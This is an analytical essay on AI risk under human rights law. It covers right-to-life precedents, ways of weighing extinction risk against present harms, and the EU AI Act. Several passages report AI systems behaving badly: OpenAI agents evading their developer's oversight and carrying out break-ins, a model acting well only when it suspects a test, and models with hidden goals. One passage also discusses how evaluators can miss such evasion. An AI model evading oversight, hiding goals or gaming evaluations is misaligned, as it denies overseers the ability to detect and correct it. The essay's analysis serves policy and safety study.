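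*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is more promising. In 1991 experts warned that methane could explode at a rubbish tip beside an Istanbul slum. The city council resisted attempts to make the tip safe or close it. In April 1993 the tip exploded, causing a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people, including nine of Maşallah Öneryıldız's family, according to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*. The Court held that a state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, tell the public about the risks, and have a procedure for finding faults. This duty protects anyone the activity might endanger, so nobody has to name the victims in advance.

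But the Court gave that ruling eleven years after the explosion. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), it had been less receptive to Swiss villagers who wanted a court to hear their objections to a new licence for a nearby nuclear power station. It held that they had not shown that the plant put them in specific and imminent danger.

### Climate change as a precedent

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned what a state owes its people when the danger is global. Four women and an association of about 2,000 older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes deadly heatwaves more common. The Court ruled by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, in part because it had not calculated how much greenhouse gas the country could still emit. The judges did not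 decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025 at the General Assembly's request. The judges unanimously held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and must meet a stringent standard when setting their targets because the threat is so serious. Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* explains that states must also regulate private companies. The opinion is not binding, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* says it carries substantial legal and political weight.

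Frontier AI resembles climate change in several legally relevant ways. The harm could be irreversible, it would cross borders, and private companies would cause much of it. A claim about AI would be easier in one respect, because only a few companies train frontier models, in data centres that governments can find. The European Court stressed that greenhouse gases come from many sources, including farms and homes, so no government can stop the harm at a single site.

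| | Istanbul rubbish tip | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | One known site | Most human activities | A few companies |
| Evidence | A report that predicted an explosion | Scientific consensus, and harm already under way | Experiments and break-ins, which experts interpret differently |
| People at risk | The neighbours | Everyone, but some far more than others | Everyone, if the result is extinction |
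| Measure of adequate action | Gas drainage required by Turkish regulations | A temperature limit and national emissions | None agreed |

The comparison fails because judges would have no scientific consensus on loss of control of AI to defer to. Both courts relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports review the published research and require government approval. The closest equivalent for AI, the International AI Safety Report, records wide disagreement about this risk.

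The risk from AI also has no measurable cause comparable to greenhouse gas emissions. Suppose a country's fair share of the world's remaining emissions is 400 million tonnes, and its government adopts a plan that allows 600 million. A judge can see that the plan is inadequate without being a climate scientist. The International Court of Justice could treat 1.5°C of warming as the limit because states had agreed on it. Nobody can convert the computing power used to train a model into a probability that people will lose control of it, and states haven't agreed on what probability would be acceptable.

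### Applying the tests to frontier AI

Governments could hardly claim they had no warning. The July break-ins were public, and Free Press Journal's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* reported that Meta and other companies had disclosed similar incidents. A threat can be reasonably foreseeable without being likely. But the warning in Istanbul was specific about the site, the gas and the missing safety equipment, whereas people who expect an AI catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. Some human rights campaigners reject the warnings altogether. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* dismisses "science fiction risks that will never materialize".

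A claimant could avoid much of this dispute by leaving extinction out of the case. The right to life protects each person, so it would be enough to show that poorly supervised AI might foreseeably help someone kill people by releasing a pathogen or shutting down hospitals. Many of the rules needed to prevent those deaths would also reduce the risk of extinction, though rules written only for misuse might not cover a system that acts on its own goals.

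In theory, jurisdiction is less of an obstacle than it looks, because extinction would kill people in the country where the developer is based, and that country owes duties to its own residents. The Committee says a country's duties also extend to people abroad whose lives a company's activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) says this arguably expands the usual rule. The European Court is stricter. On the day it ruled for the Swiss association, it rejected a climate complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries because they were outside those countries' jurisdiction.

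Finding somewhere to bring the claim is much harder. The United States has not ratified the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Committee, China has not ratified the Covenant itself, and neither country is subject to the European Court. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states whatever they have ratified. Under that argument China has a duty, but there is still no court where anyone could bring a claim against it. An American could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, but the United States does not regard its recommendations as binding.

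Individuals would struggle to bring such a case even in Europe. The Court turned away the four Swiss women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough to count as victims, and it does not let people sue only on the public's behalf. If AI endangers everyone equally, nobody could show that they are especially at risk. The Court did let the association sue for its members, but it designed that exception for climate change. It also said that states' legal obligations under the European Convention are to people alive now, though the burden on future generations strengthened the case for judges to intervene.

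Another state might be a better claimant. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the International Court of Justice held that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent serious climate harm. If the same were true of AI, any country might have a legal interest in how the United States supervises its laboratories. But neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so the more realistic route is for the General Assembly to request another advisory opinion, which needs neither country's consent.

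If a court did reach the merits, *Öneryıldız* suggests that a state might have to license the largest training projects, inspect developers' security, require them to report incidents and tell the public what went wrong. Passing a law would not be enough, since Turkey already had safety regulations for rubbish tips. But judges usually let governments choose their methods, so the right to life is unlikely to require any particular measure, such as a pause. Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that states should not authorise AI products until their potential harms are "fully understood". Taken literally, that would block almost any new technology and is hard to reconcile with the Committee's limit on disproportionate burdens.

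Most claims today would probably fail for lack of proof. In the Swiss case, the European Court separated four links: from emissions to climate change, from climate change to people's rights, from the state's failures to particular people's injuries, and from the total harm to one state's share of it. A claim about AI could fail at the equivalent of the first link, because nobody has shown that training more capable models leads to a loss of control. The Court can relax its standard of proof when only the government has the evidence, but companies hold much of the evidence about frontier AI.

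For that reason, Druzin and colleagues suggest requiring developers to prove that their products are safe. They acknowledge that this use of precaution lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof.

### A duty or a permission?

Druzin and colleagues describe a weaker version of precaution, which permits but does not require states to regulate an uncertain risk. This weaker version has firmer support. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted frontier AI could make the same argument if a trading partner challenged its rules, even though experts disagree about the danger.

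Most of the critics Druzin and colleagues answer object to precaution as policy. John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are not, so regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that precaution would slow innovation and growth. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, an influential critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This answers McGinnis well, because waiting to learn more works only if people survive the first failure. But it shows only that regulation would be sensible, and a legal duty to regulate is harder to establish.

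Another objection is that stretching human rights to cover every serious problem makes them less useful. One commenter in the 2022 online discussion *Would it make sense to use human rights law* called this "human rights inflation". The Committee's 1984 comment on nuclear weapons weakens the objection, since the right to life has covered at least one threat to civilisation for four decades.

### Acting before the injury

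Human rights cases usually begin after somebody has been harmed. A court identifies the victim, finds the state responsible and orders a remedy, none of which could happen after an extinction. But the law also includes duties to prevent harm, and Yuval Shany, General Comment 36's lead author, compared waiting until the last minute to "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". Druzin and colleagues add that states would have to investigate AI attacks that fell short of extinction and prosecute those responsible, which might deter developers from taking larger risks.

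Courts can also order interim measures, which require a state to suspend an action while they consider a case. The Committee says that a state must not execute a prisoner while such a measure is in force. In principle, a court could halt an AI training project in the same way, but it would normally need evidence of imminent and irreparable harm. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening the MOX plant, which would make nuclear fuel beside the Irish Sea. The tribunal ordered the two countries to exchange information about the risks and cooperate in managing them, but it did not stop the plant from opening.

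Litigation is also slow. The Swiss women first asked their government to act in 2016 and won in 2024. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* still listed the case as in progress in April 2026. If the AI researchers who fear a catastrophe this decade are right, a similar case about AI might not finish in time.

### What companies owe when everyone is at risk

Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should carry out due diligence, and the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. Extinction is the worst possible outcome on all three, so a company that believes its models could cause it should prioritize that risk even if it thinks the probability is low.

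Some of the usual steps do not work for a harm that would affect everyone. An AI company cannot consult eight billion people the way a mining company can consult the village beside its mine. When direct consultation is impossible, the Principles recommend alternatives such as independent experts, which for frontier AI would mean outside testers with enough access to contradict the company. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so the company would have to rely entirely on prevention. If it could not reduce the risk to a level it could justify publicly, it should not go ahead.

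Under the Principles, supporting human rights in one area does not make up for failing to respect them in another, so the prospect of curing cancer would not excuse careless testing. The Principles are less helpful to a company that expects a more reckless rival to build the same model if the company stops. Under them, companies should use their influence over suppliers and business partners, which usually do not include competitors.

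## How should a chance of extinction be weighed against harm happening now?

The law largely lets governments, companies and donors decide how to divide their money between preventing a possible catastrophe and helping people already hurt by a false debt or a wrongful arrest. Two ways of comparing these options can give opposite answers. One is to estimate how many deaths each option would prevent on average. The other is to ask what each person can demand of those with power over them, regardless of the totals.

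### Counting only people alive now

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so the expected number of deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the probability) is 83 million. A safety programme that cuts the chance from 1 percent to 0.999 percent would save 83,000 lives in expectation. This calculation leaves out everyone not yet born.

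Whether that is a good use of money depends on the alternatives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, nets would save 83,000 people for $415 million, so the safety programme would do better only if it cost less.

The table shows how the expected number of lives saved changes with the size of the risk and the share of it that a programme removes.

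| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | A tenth removed | A thousandth removed | A millionth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 million | 83 million | 830,000 | 830 |
| 1% | 83 million | 8.3 million | 83,000 | 83 |
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 83,000 | 830 | Less than 1 |
| One in a million | 8,300 | 830 | 8 | Less than 1 |

People argue mostly about the first column, where experts and forecasters typically give answers from under half a percent to 10 percent. The share removed matters just as much, but far less is known about it. Nobody has measured how much any safety programme lowers the chance of extinction, and reasonable guesses could differ by a factor of thousands. A programme could even raise the risk, for instance by making a dangerous system look safe. If the programme in the example had a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by a thousandth and a 40 percent chance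 of raising it by the same amount, it would save only 16,600 lives in expectation.

Counting deaths also leaves out most of the harm AI has done to human rights so far. Robodebt's 400,000 false debts, for example, would add very little to the count.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend much more on prevention even if future generations do not matter. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they estimate at least a 17 percent chance that a catastrophe will kill at least 5 billion people in the next hundred years. They conclude that an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

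Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a saved life at $7 million or more, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that would go to Americans already alive.

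This conclusion depends on the 0.1-point figure. If the measures achieved only half as much, the benefit would be $323 billion and they would fail the test. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

Passing the test also does not make the measures the best way to save lives. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million expected lives worldwide at $80,000 each, sixteen times the price of saving a life with bed nets. Most of the money would be spent on pandemics, and only about $10 billion on AI. That $10 billion would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points to match the cost per life saved of bed nets.

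Concern for people alive today can also support taking a very large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence which cured ageing would give them 1,400. If it kills everyone with probability *x*, launching it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97 percent qualifies. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

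The 97 percent figure assumes that the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, waiting is often the better choice in his models, though usually for less than ten years. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would save lives only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of them, the threshold would be 0.075 points. This calculation counts only people alive today, and Bostrom wrote in an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not argue that doing so is correct.

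### The people who would never be born

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. By the same calculation, the programme that saves 83,000 living people would save 100 billion people when future lives are included.

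Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice*, warning that humanity can now destroy itself, "severing our entire future and everything we could become". He also argues that people who inherited a civilisation from ten thousand generations should not be the ones to lose it. Philosophers who give the far future this much weight are called longtermists.

Shulman and Thornley think this argument has unacceptable implications. If the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would soon remove a government that did so. Shulman and Thornley would give longtermism a smaller role, such as persuading citizens to pay for refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

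Thorstad disputes the size of the benefit on the longtermists' own terms. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent and humanity survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries in all, including this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival from 80 to 90 percent, so the expected gain is a tenth of five centuries, or half a century. If the risk is 2 percent, survivors can expect fifty centuries, but halving this century's risk adds only one percentage point to the chance of survival, so the expected gain is still half a century. The gain is the same because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a proportionally shorter future to save.

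Thorstad also reworks Bostrom's calculation. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction can be no higher than about two in a million per century, some 100,000 times lower than many longtermists' estimates for this century. Ignoring other dangers can be just as misleading. Thorstad revises an estimate that biosecurity spending would save a year of life for every $18 to $50. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction from all sources every century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

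The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. Survivors can then expect a thousand more centuries, so halving this century's risk is worth a hundred centuries instead of half a century. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a "time of perils" is weak. But someone who gives it only a 10 percent chance, and otherwise accepts Thorstad's model, should still value the reduction at about ten centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes this reply, arguing that Thorstad's conclusion requires the chance of ever reaching a very low risk to be close to zero. The reply is good, but it means that nearly all the expected benefit comes from a future that the person making the calculation considers unlikely.

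Other longtermists doubt that survival should be the only priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on survival makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls "Dichotomy". If many futures lie in between, making a surviving civilisation fairer could matter as much as making survival more likely. For example, a right to challenge automated decisions might last for generations if countries adopt it early. Someone who cares mainly about the far future could therefore have good reason to work on AI's present harms.

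Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to longtermism as a whole. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they grouped it with six related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and traced them all to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that these beliefs drive the race to build general AI and that the race is already hurting marginalised people. They said engineers should instead build systems for specific tasks, which they can test properly.

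An idea's history does not settle whether it is true, and people can fear AI without being longtermists. Häggström calls longtermism an "impractical detour" when AI might kill everyone now alive, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). Torres's complaint about what longtermist reasoning permits is harder to answer. In 2002 Bostrom called even the worst wars and epidemics so far "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist, suggested in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries do more to shape the future. That view is very hard to reconcile with equal human rights.

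### How low should the bar be?

The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that public debate about AI has neglected this rule. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. The managers aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while engineers thought the actual risk was about one in 100.

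Price suggests using commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could kill everyone. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because a one-in-10-million chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 830 expected deaths, compared with 0.00002 for the same chance of losing a plane carrying 200 people.

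Price also argues that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction need stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing the risk would be far worse than wrongly investigating it. Criminal courts make the prosecution prove its case for a similar reason, which is that convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price accuses *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against doomsday talk of dismissing the risk without any evidence. Price's argument for studying the danger is convincing, but a ban on a particular kind of AI would need further argument, because a ban has drawbacks that a study does not.

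The standard objection is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to kill 10^20 people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. If you give the threat even a one-in-10^18 chance of being real, paying saves a hundred lives in expectation. Someone who always follows such calculations can be exploited by anyone who invents a large enough catastrophe.

Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". They are, but a programme's value depends on how much it changes the probability, and the programme in the first example changed it by one in 100,000. Even a change that small is within the range of ordinary safety policy. Road accidents kill about one American in 8,000 each year, and government rules for cars remove only part of that risk. Bostrom's example, a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point, is much closer to the mugger's threat.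 It would save, on average, only 83 of the people now alive, and the rest of the hundred million lives depend on a future lasting a billion years.

### What rights rule out

People who add up expected lives assume that gains to some can make up for a loss to another. Rights theorists deny this. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. Suppose a company could save 83,000 expected lives by training a safety monitor on stolen medical records. For Nozick, the theft would violate the patients' rights even if the monitor saved ten times as many people.

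Human rights law allows a state to limit privacy when the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate, but it prohibits torture whatever the benefit. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". Extinction would surely qualify, but the exception is easier to defend for a last resort against a probable disaster than for a measure that reduces the risk by one in 100,000.

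The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed comparing individual people's complaints instead of adding them together. The safety programme improves each person's chance of survival by one in 100,000. A family that loses its home over a false debt has a much stronger complaint than anyone who misses out on that small improvement, so on this approach the family comes first. But if the catastrophe happened, all 8.3 billion people would have the strongest complaint possible. Philosophers in Scanlon's tradition disagree about whether to compare complaints before or after the outcome is known.

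Rights give less guidance on how to divide a budget. A foundation that pays for AI safety research instead of helping people with false debts has violated nobody's rights. But the government that issued those debts owes people their money back, and it cannot keep the money on the grounds that it would save more expected lives elsewhere.

### Imposing a risk of death

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say the man wronged the stranger. A sceptic could answer that the stranger lost nothing, so the man was wicked but violated no right. Many legal systems punish such conduct as reckless endangerment even if nobody gets hurt.

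If every risk imposed without consent were a violation, though, nobody could drive a car. Häggström describes a dilemma posed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everyone a veto would stop any project that affects many people, but anything less exposes some of them to risk without their consent. Hansson answers that people may impose a risk on others as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to everyone's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, since most people benefit from roads and drivers need licences and insurance. Frontier AI does not yet qualify, because a few companies choose the level of risk for everyone and no insurer could compensate anybody after human extinction.

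Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that would probably lengthen the patient's life. Superintelligence would affect billions of people who want different things. Bostrom accepts that an early launch is a better bet for the old, the sick and the poor than for people who are young and comfortable. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution could organise such a vote today, and the losing side would still bear the risk, but elected governments could at least take the decision away from the companies.

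People working in secrecy and haste have taken such risks without public consent before. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead with the test in July 1945 without asking the public, though the written report on the question called further work "highly desirable".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance that continuing to develop AI causes human extinction, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. A 2 percent chance of extinction amounts to 166 million expected deaths. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

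What developers believe affects how much blame they deserve. An executive who carelessly puts the risk of extinction at one in a billion may be negligent, but one who puts it at 10 percent and carries on is knowingly risking everyone's life. Developers usually defend themselves by saying that somebody less careful would otherwise do the same work. Suppose the chance of extinction is 12 percent if a careful company stays out of AI development and 10 percent if it joins. Joining would reduce expected deaths by 166 million, so the company ought to join if only the number of deaths matters.

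On a rights-based view the defence is weaker, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because a worse surgeon is waiting. The two-point difference is also an estimate by a company that profits from joining, and if every company reasons this way, together they create the race that each uses as its excuse. The defence would be more credible from a company that published its estimate and campaigned for limits on itself and its rivals.

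### Whom extinction would wrong

An AI developer that recklessly killed everyone would wrong 8.3 billion people. It is much less clear that the developer would also wrong the people who would then never be born. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord himself once took comfort in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all, since people who never exist cannot suffer.

Parfit identified a related puzzle, the non-identity problem. Suppose a government installs an AI surveillance system that nobody can ever remove. It changes how people live, so different couples meet and have different children. The people alive in 2150 would never have existed without the system, and if their lives are worth living, they cannot say that it made them worse off. Many philosophers think the system still wrongs them. Whoever is alive in 2150 will have a right to privacy, and the system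 will violate it.

That answer does not work for extinction, which leaves no one to hold the right. In a 2017 article, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns used Scanlon's theory to argue that human extinction would be wrong only because of what it did to people who exist, such as early death, pain and despair. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would die out without anyone being wronged. On her view, the calculation should include the 83 million expected deaths in the first example but not Bostrom's 10^16 future lives.

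Longtermists can reply that an outcome may be worse even if it is worse for nobody. Because that is a claim about what is good, it may give a government a reason to prevent extinction without giving any unborn person a right to be born.

Extinction may also take more from the living than their remaining years. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die a natural death. Many people would see less point in looking for a cure for cancer or planting a forest, so losing a future they will never see would damage their own lives. A permanent tyranny that used AI to stay in power would also harm the living, and it would then violate the rights of every generation born under it. Future people's rights therefore count more clearly against such a tyranny than against extinction, which would prevent those people from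 being born.

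## Would the same rules reduce both dangers?

If the same laws reduced both dangers, people who disagree about how to weigh a false debt against a chance of extinction would have less to argue about. Türk and many others ask for roughly the same measures against both: incident reporting, independent testing, human rights due diligence, liability, protection for whistleblowers, and red lines. To see how well each measure works against each danger, we can apply it to two cases. One is a benefits system like the Dutch one, which picked out parents of foreign descent for fraud checks. The other is a frontier model that evades its developer's oversight, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

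### Six remedies applied to two cases

| Remedy | What it would catch in a biased benefits system | What it would catch in a frontier model that evades oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Little, until someone compares many cases | Break-ins and near misses, if the developer notices them |
| Independent testing | Unequal treatment, if testers have data on ethnicity or nationality | Frequent misbehaviour, but perhaps not rare or concealed misbehaviour |
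| Human rights due diligence | Suspicious inputs and the lack of a fair appeal | Missing safeguards, but not a hidden goal |
| Liability | Harm to people who can prove it | Limited damage, such as a break-in, but not extinction |
| Whistleblower protection | Abuses that officials know about | Dangers that employees recognise |
| Red lines | Forbidden uses and inputs, which inspectors can check | Forbidden behaviour, if a reliable test for it exists |

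A false accusation of fraud looks like a clerical error until somebody compares thousands of them. The EU's AI Act can count a breach of fundamental rights law as a serious incident, but nobody can report it until somebody finds the pattern. With frontier AI, the most useful report comes before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the break-in, and a law that required reports only of injuries would not have made them report it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, even if nobody is injured, as long as the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

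The two jobs differ most in testing. Suppose a benefits program flags 5 percent of applicants from the majority and 10 percent of applicants from a minority. An auditor who draws 1,000 files from each group should find about 50 flags in one and 100 in the other. The gap of 50 is more than four times its standard error, so it's very unlikely to be chance. A statistician with the right records could do this in an afternoon, but those records are often unavailable, and an auditor who doesn't know applicants' ethnicity cannot compare ethnic groups. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, now lets more organisations process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions, but does not require them to check for it.

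Now suppose that a frontier model tries to evade oversight in one task out of 10,000. An evaluator who gives it 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. If customers gave the same model a million tasks a day, it would make about 100 attempts. More tests won't help if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, as Claude Opus 4 tended to do in the blackmail experiment. The evaluator then has to build more realistic tests, examine the model's reasoning and monitor its real work. Few people have both the skills to do that and the knowledge of benefits offices needed to audit welfare software.

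A due diligence requirement would have made the Dutch tax authority ask parents how a fraud check affected them and explain why it used nationality as an input. The same requirement would make an AI company explain who could switch a model off and what risk the company was willing to impose on everyone else. But a model could pass such a review and still have a goal that its developer hasn't discovered.

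The effect of liability depends largely on which injuries the law recognises. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damaged property. Parents could use it if a defective chatbot injured their child, but a family wrongly accused of fraud could not, because the directive excludes discrimination and purely financial loss. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in other cases involving AI. Because nobody could sue after human extinction, liability may make companies that build frontier models more careful about limited accidents but not about extinction.

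Whistleblower protection needs the least adapting, because it relies on what insiders already know. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote an internal memo concluding that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the memo, and it did not become public until 2020. A safe way to reach an outside regulator might have exposed the scandal three years sooner. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They would help an engineer whose employer had hidden a failed safety test, but not one who saw a warning and misunderstood it, as some of OpenAI's staff did.

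Red lines are easiest to enforce when they forbid a particular use of AI. An inspector can find out whether a fraud model takes nationality into account or whether police have connected face recognition to live cameras. A rule such as "No system may resist being shut down" forbids a behaviour, so enforcing it depends on having a reliable test for that behaviour. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by forbidding something they can see, such as training a model above a certain size without outside evaluators.

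One institution could therefore receive reports, protect informants, demand documents and impose fines in both cases, since investigators and lawyers do that work in much the same way. It would need a separate team of testers for each danger, each with a guaranteed budget, or it might drop one job, as Britain's AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias. It would also need enough independence to defy ministers when investigating a tax authority, and to investigate OpenAI without relying on the company's goodwill.

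### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act is the best existing test of whether one law can deal with both dangers. It bans a few uses, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile, and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. It allows other sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk, but attaches duties to them. A third set of rules covers general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable ones have extra duties to deal with "systemic risk".

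| | Bans | High-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | A forbidden use | A sensitive use, such as hiring, policing or deciding on benefits | A model's capabilities, which the law presumes are high enough above 10^25 training operations |
| Main duties | Do not sell or use it | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep logs, provide human oversight | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
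| Chief concern | Rights | Rights, health and safety | Large-scale harm, including loss of control |
| When they apply | February 2025, with additions in December 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The Act's high-risk duties would have caught much of what went wrong in the Netherlands, because the tax authority would have had to examine its data for bias, keep records and assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the software. These duties would probably not have applied to Robodebt, the automated system with the most victims, because the Act excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, and Robodebt used a simple formula of this kind to average income.

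The layers overlap more than the division suggests. According to the EU regulation, the duties for high-risk systems address "unpredictable model behaviour" and attacks by outsiders as well as bias. The regulation's definition of systemic risk also includes rights. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

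The 2026 amendment brought the two jobs closer together in the Commission's AI Office. The office already supervised general-purpose models, and it now also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside very large online platforms. It could examine both whether the model behind Grok would help an attacker and whether Grok undresses people in photographs. But national authorities still supervise a benefits office that uses AI, so a family in the Dutch parents' position would have to turn to a different regulator.

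### How the Code of Practice ranked the risks

The Act did not specify how developers should deal with systemic risks. The Commission asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice, and companies, researchers and campaigners commented on each draft. The first draft, in November 2024, required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider.

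The Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, a digital rights group, complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become optional. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the talks because the draft did too little to protect people's access to reliable information.

The final code, published in July 2025, gave them part of what they wanted. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their model threatens fundamental rights, but they decide whether such a threat is systemic. A company can therefore conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model, but it must always treat loss of control as one.

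The Act's definition partly supports this ranking. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and the hospital algorithm discriminated without being one of them. It also makes sense to look for bias where an employer or an official uses a system, because the same model may do harm in one office but not in another. But the argument assumes that the high-risk duties are in place to address the discrimination that the code leaves out.

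### Enforcement for one set of duties, delay for the other

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as benefits, hiring and policing, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. It set a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In March the European Parliament had backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

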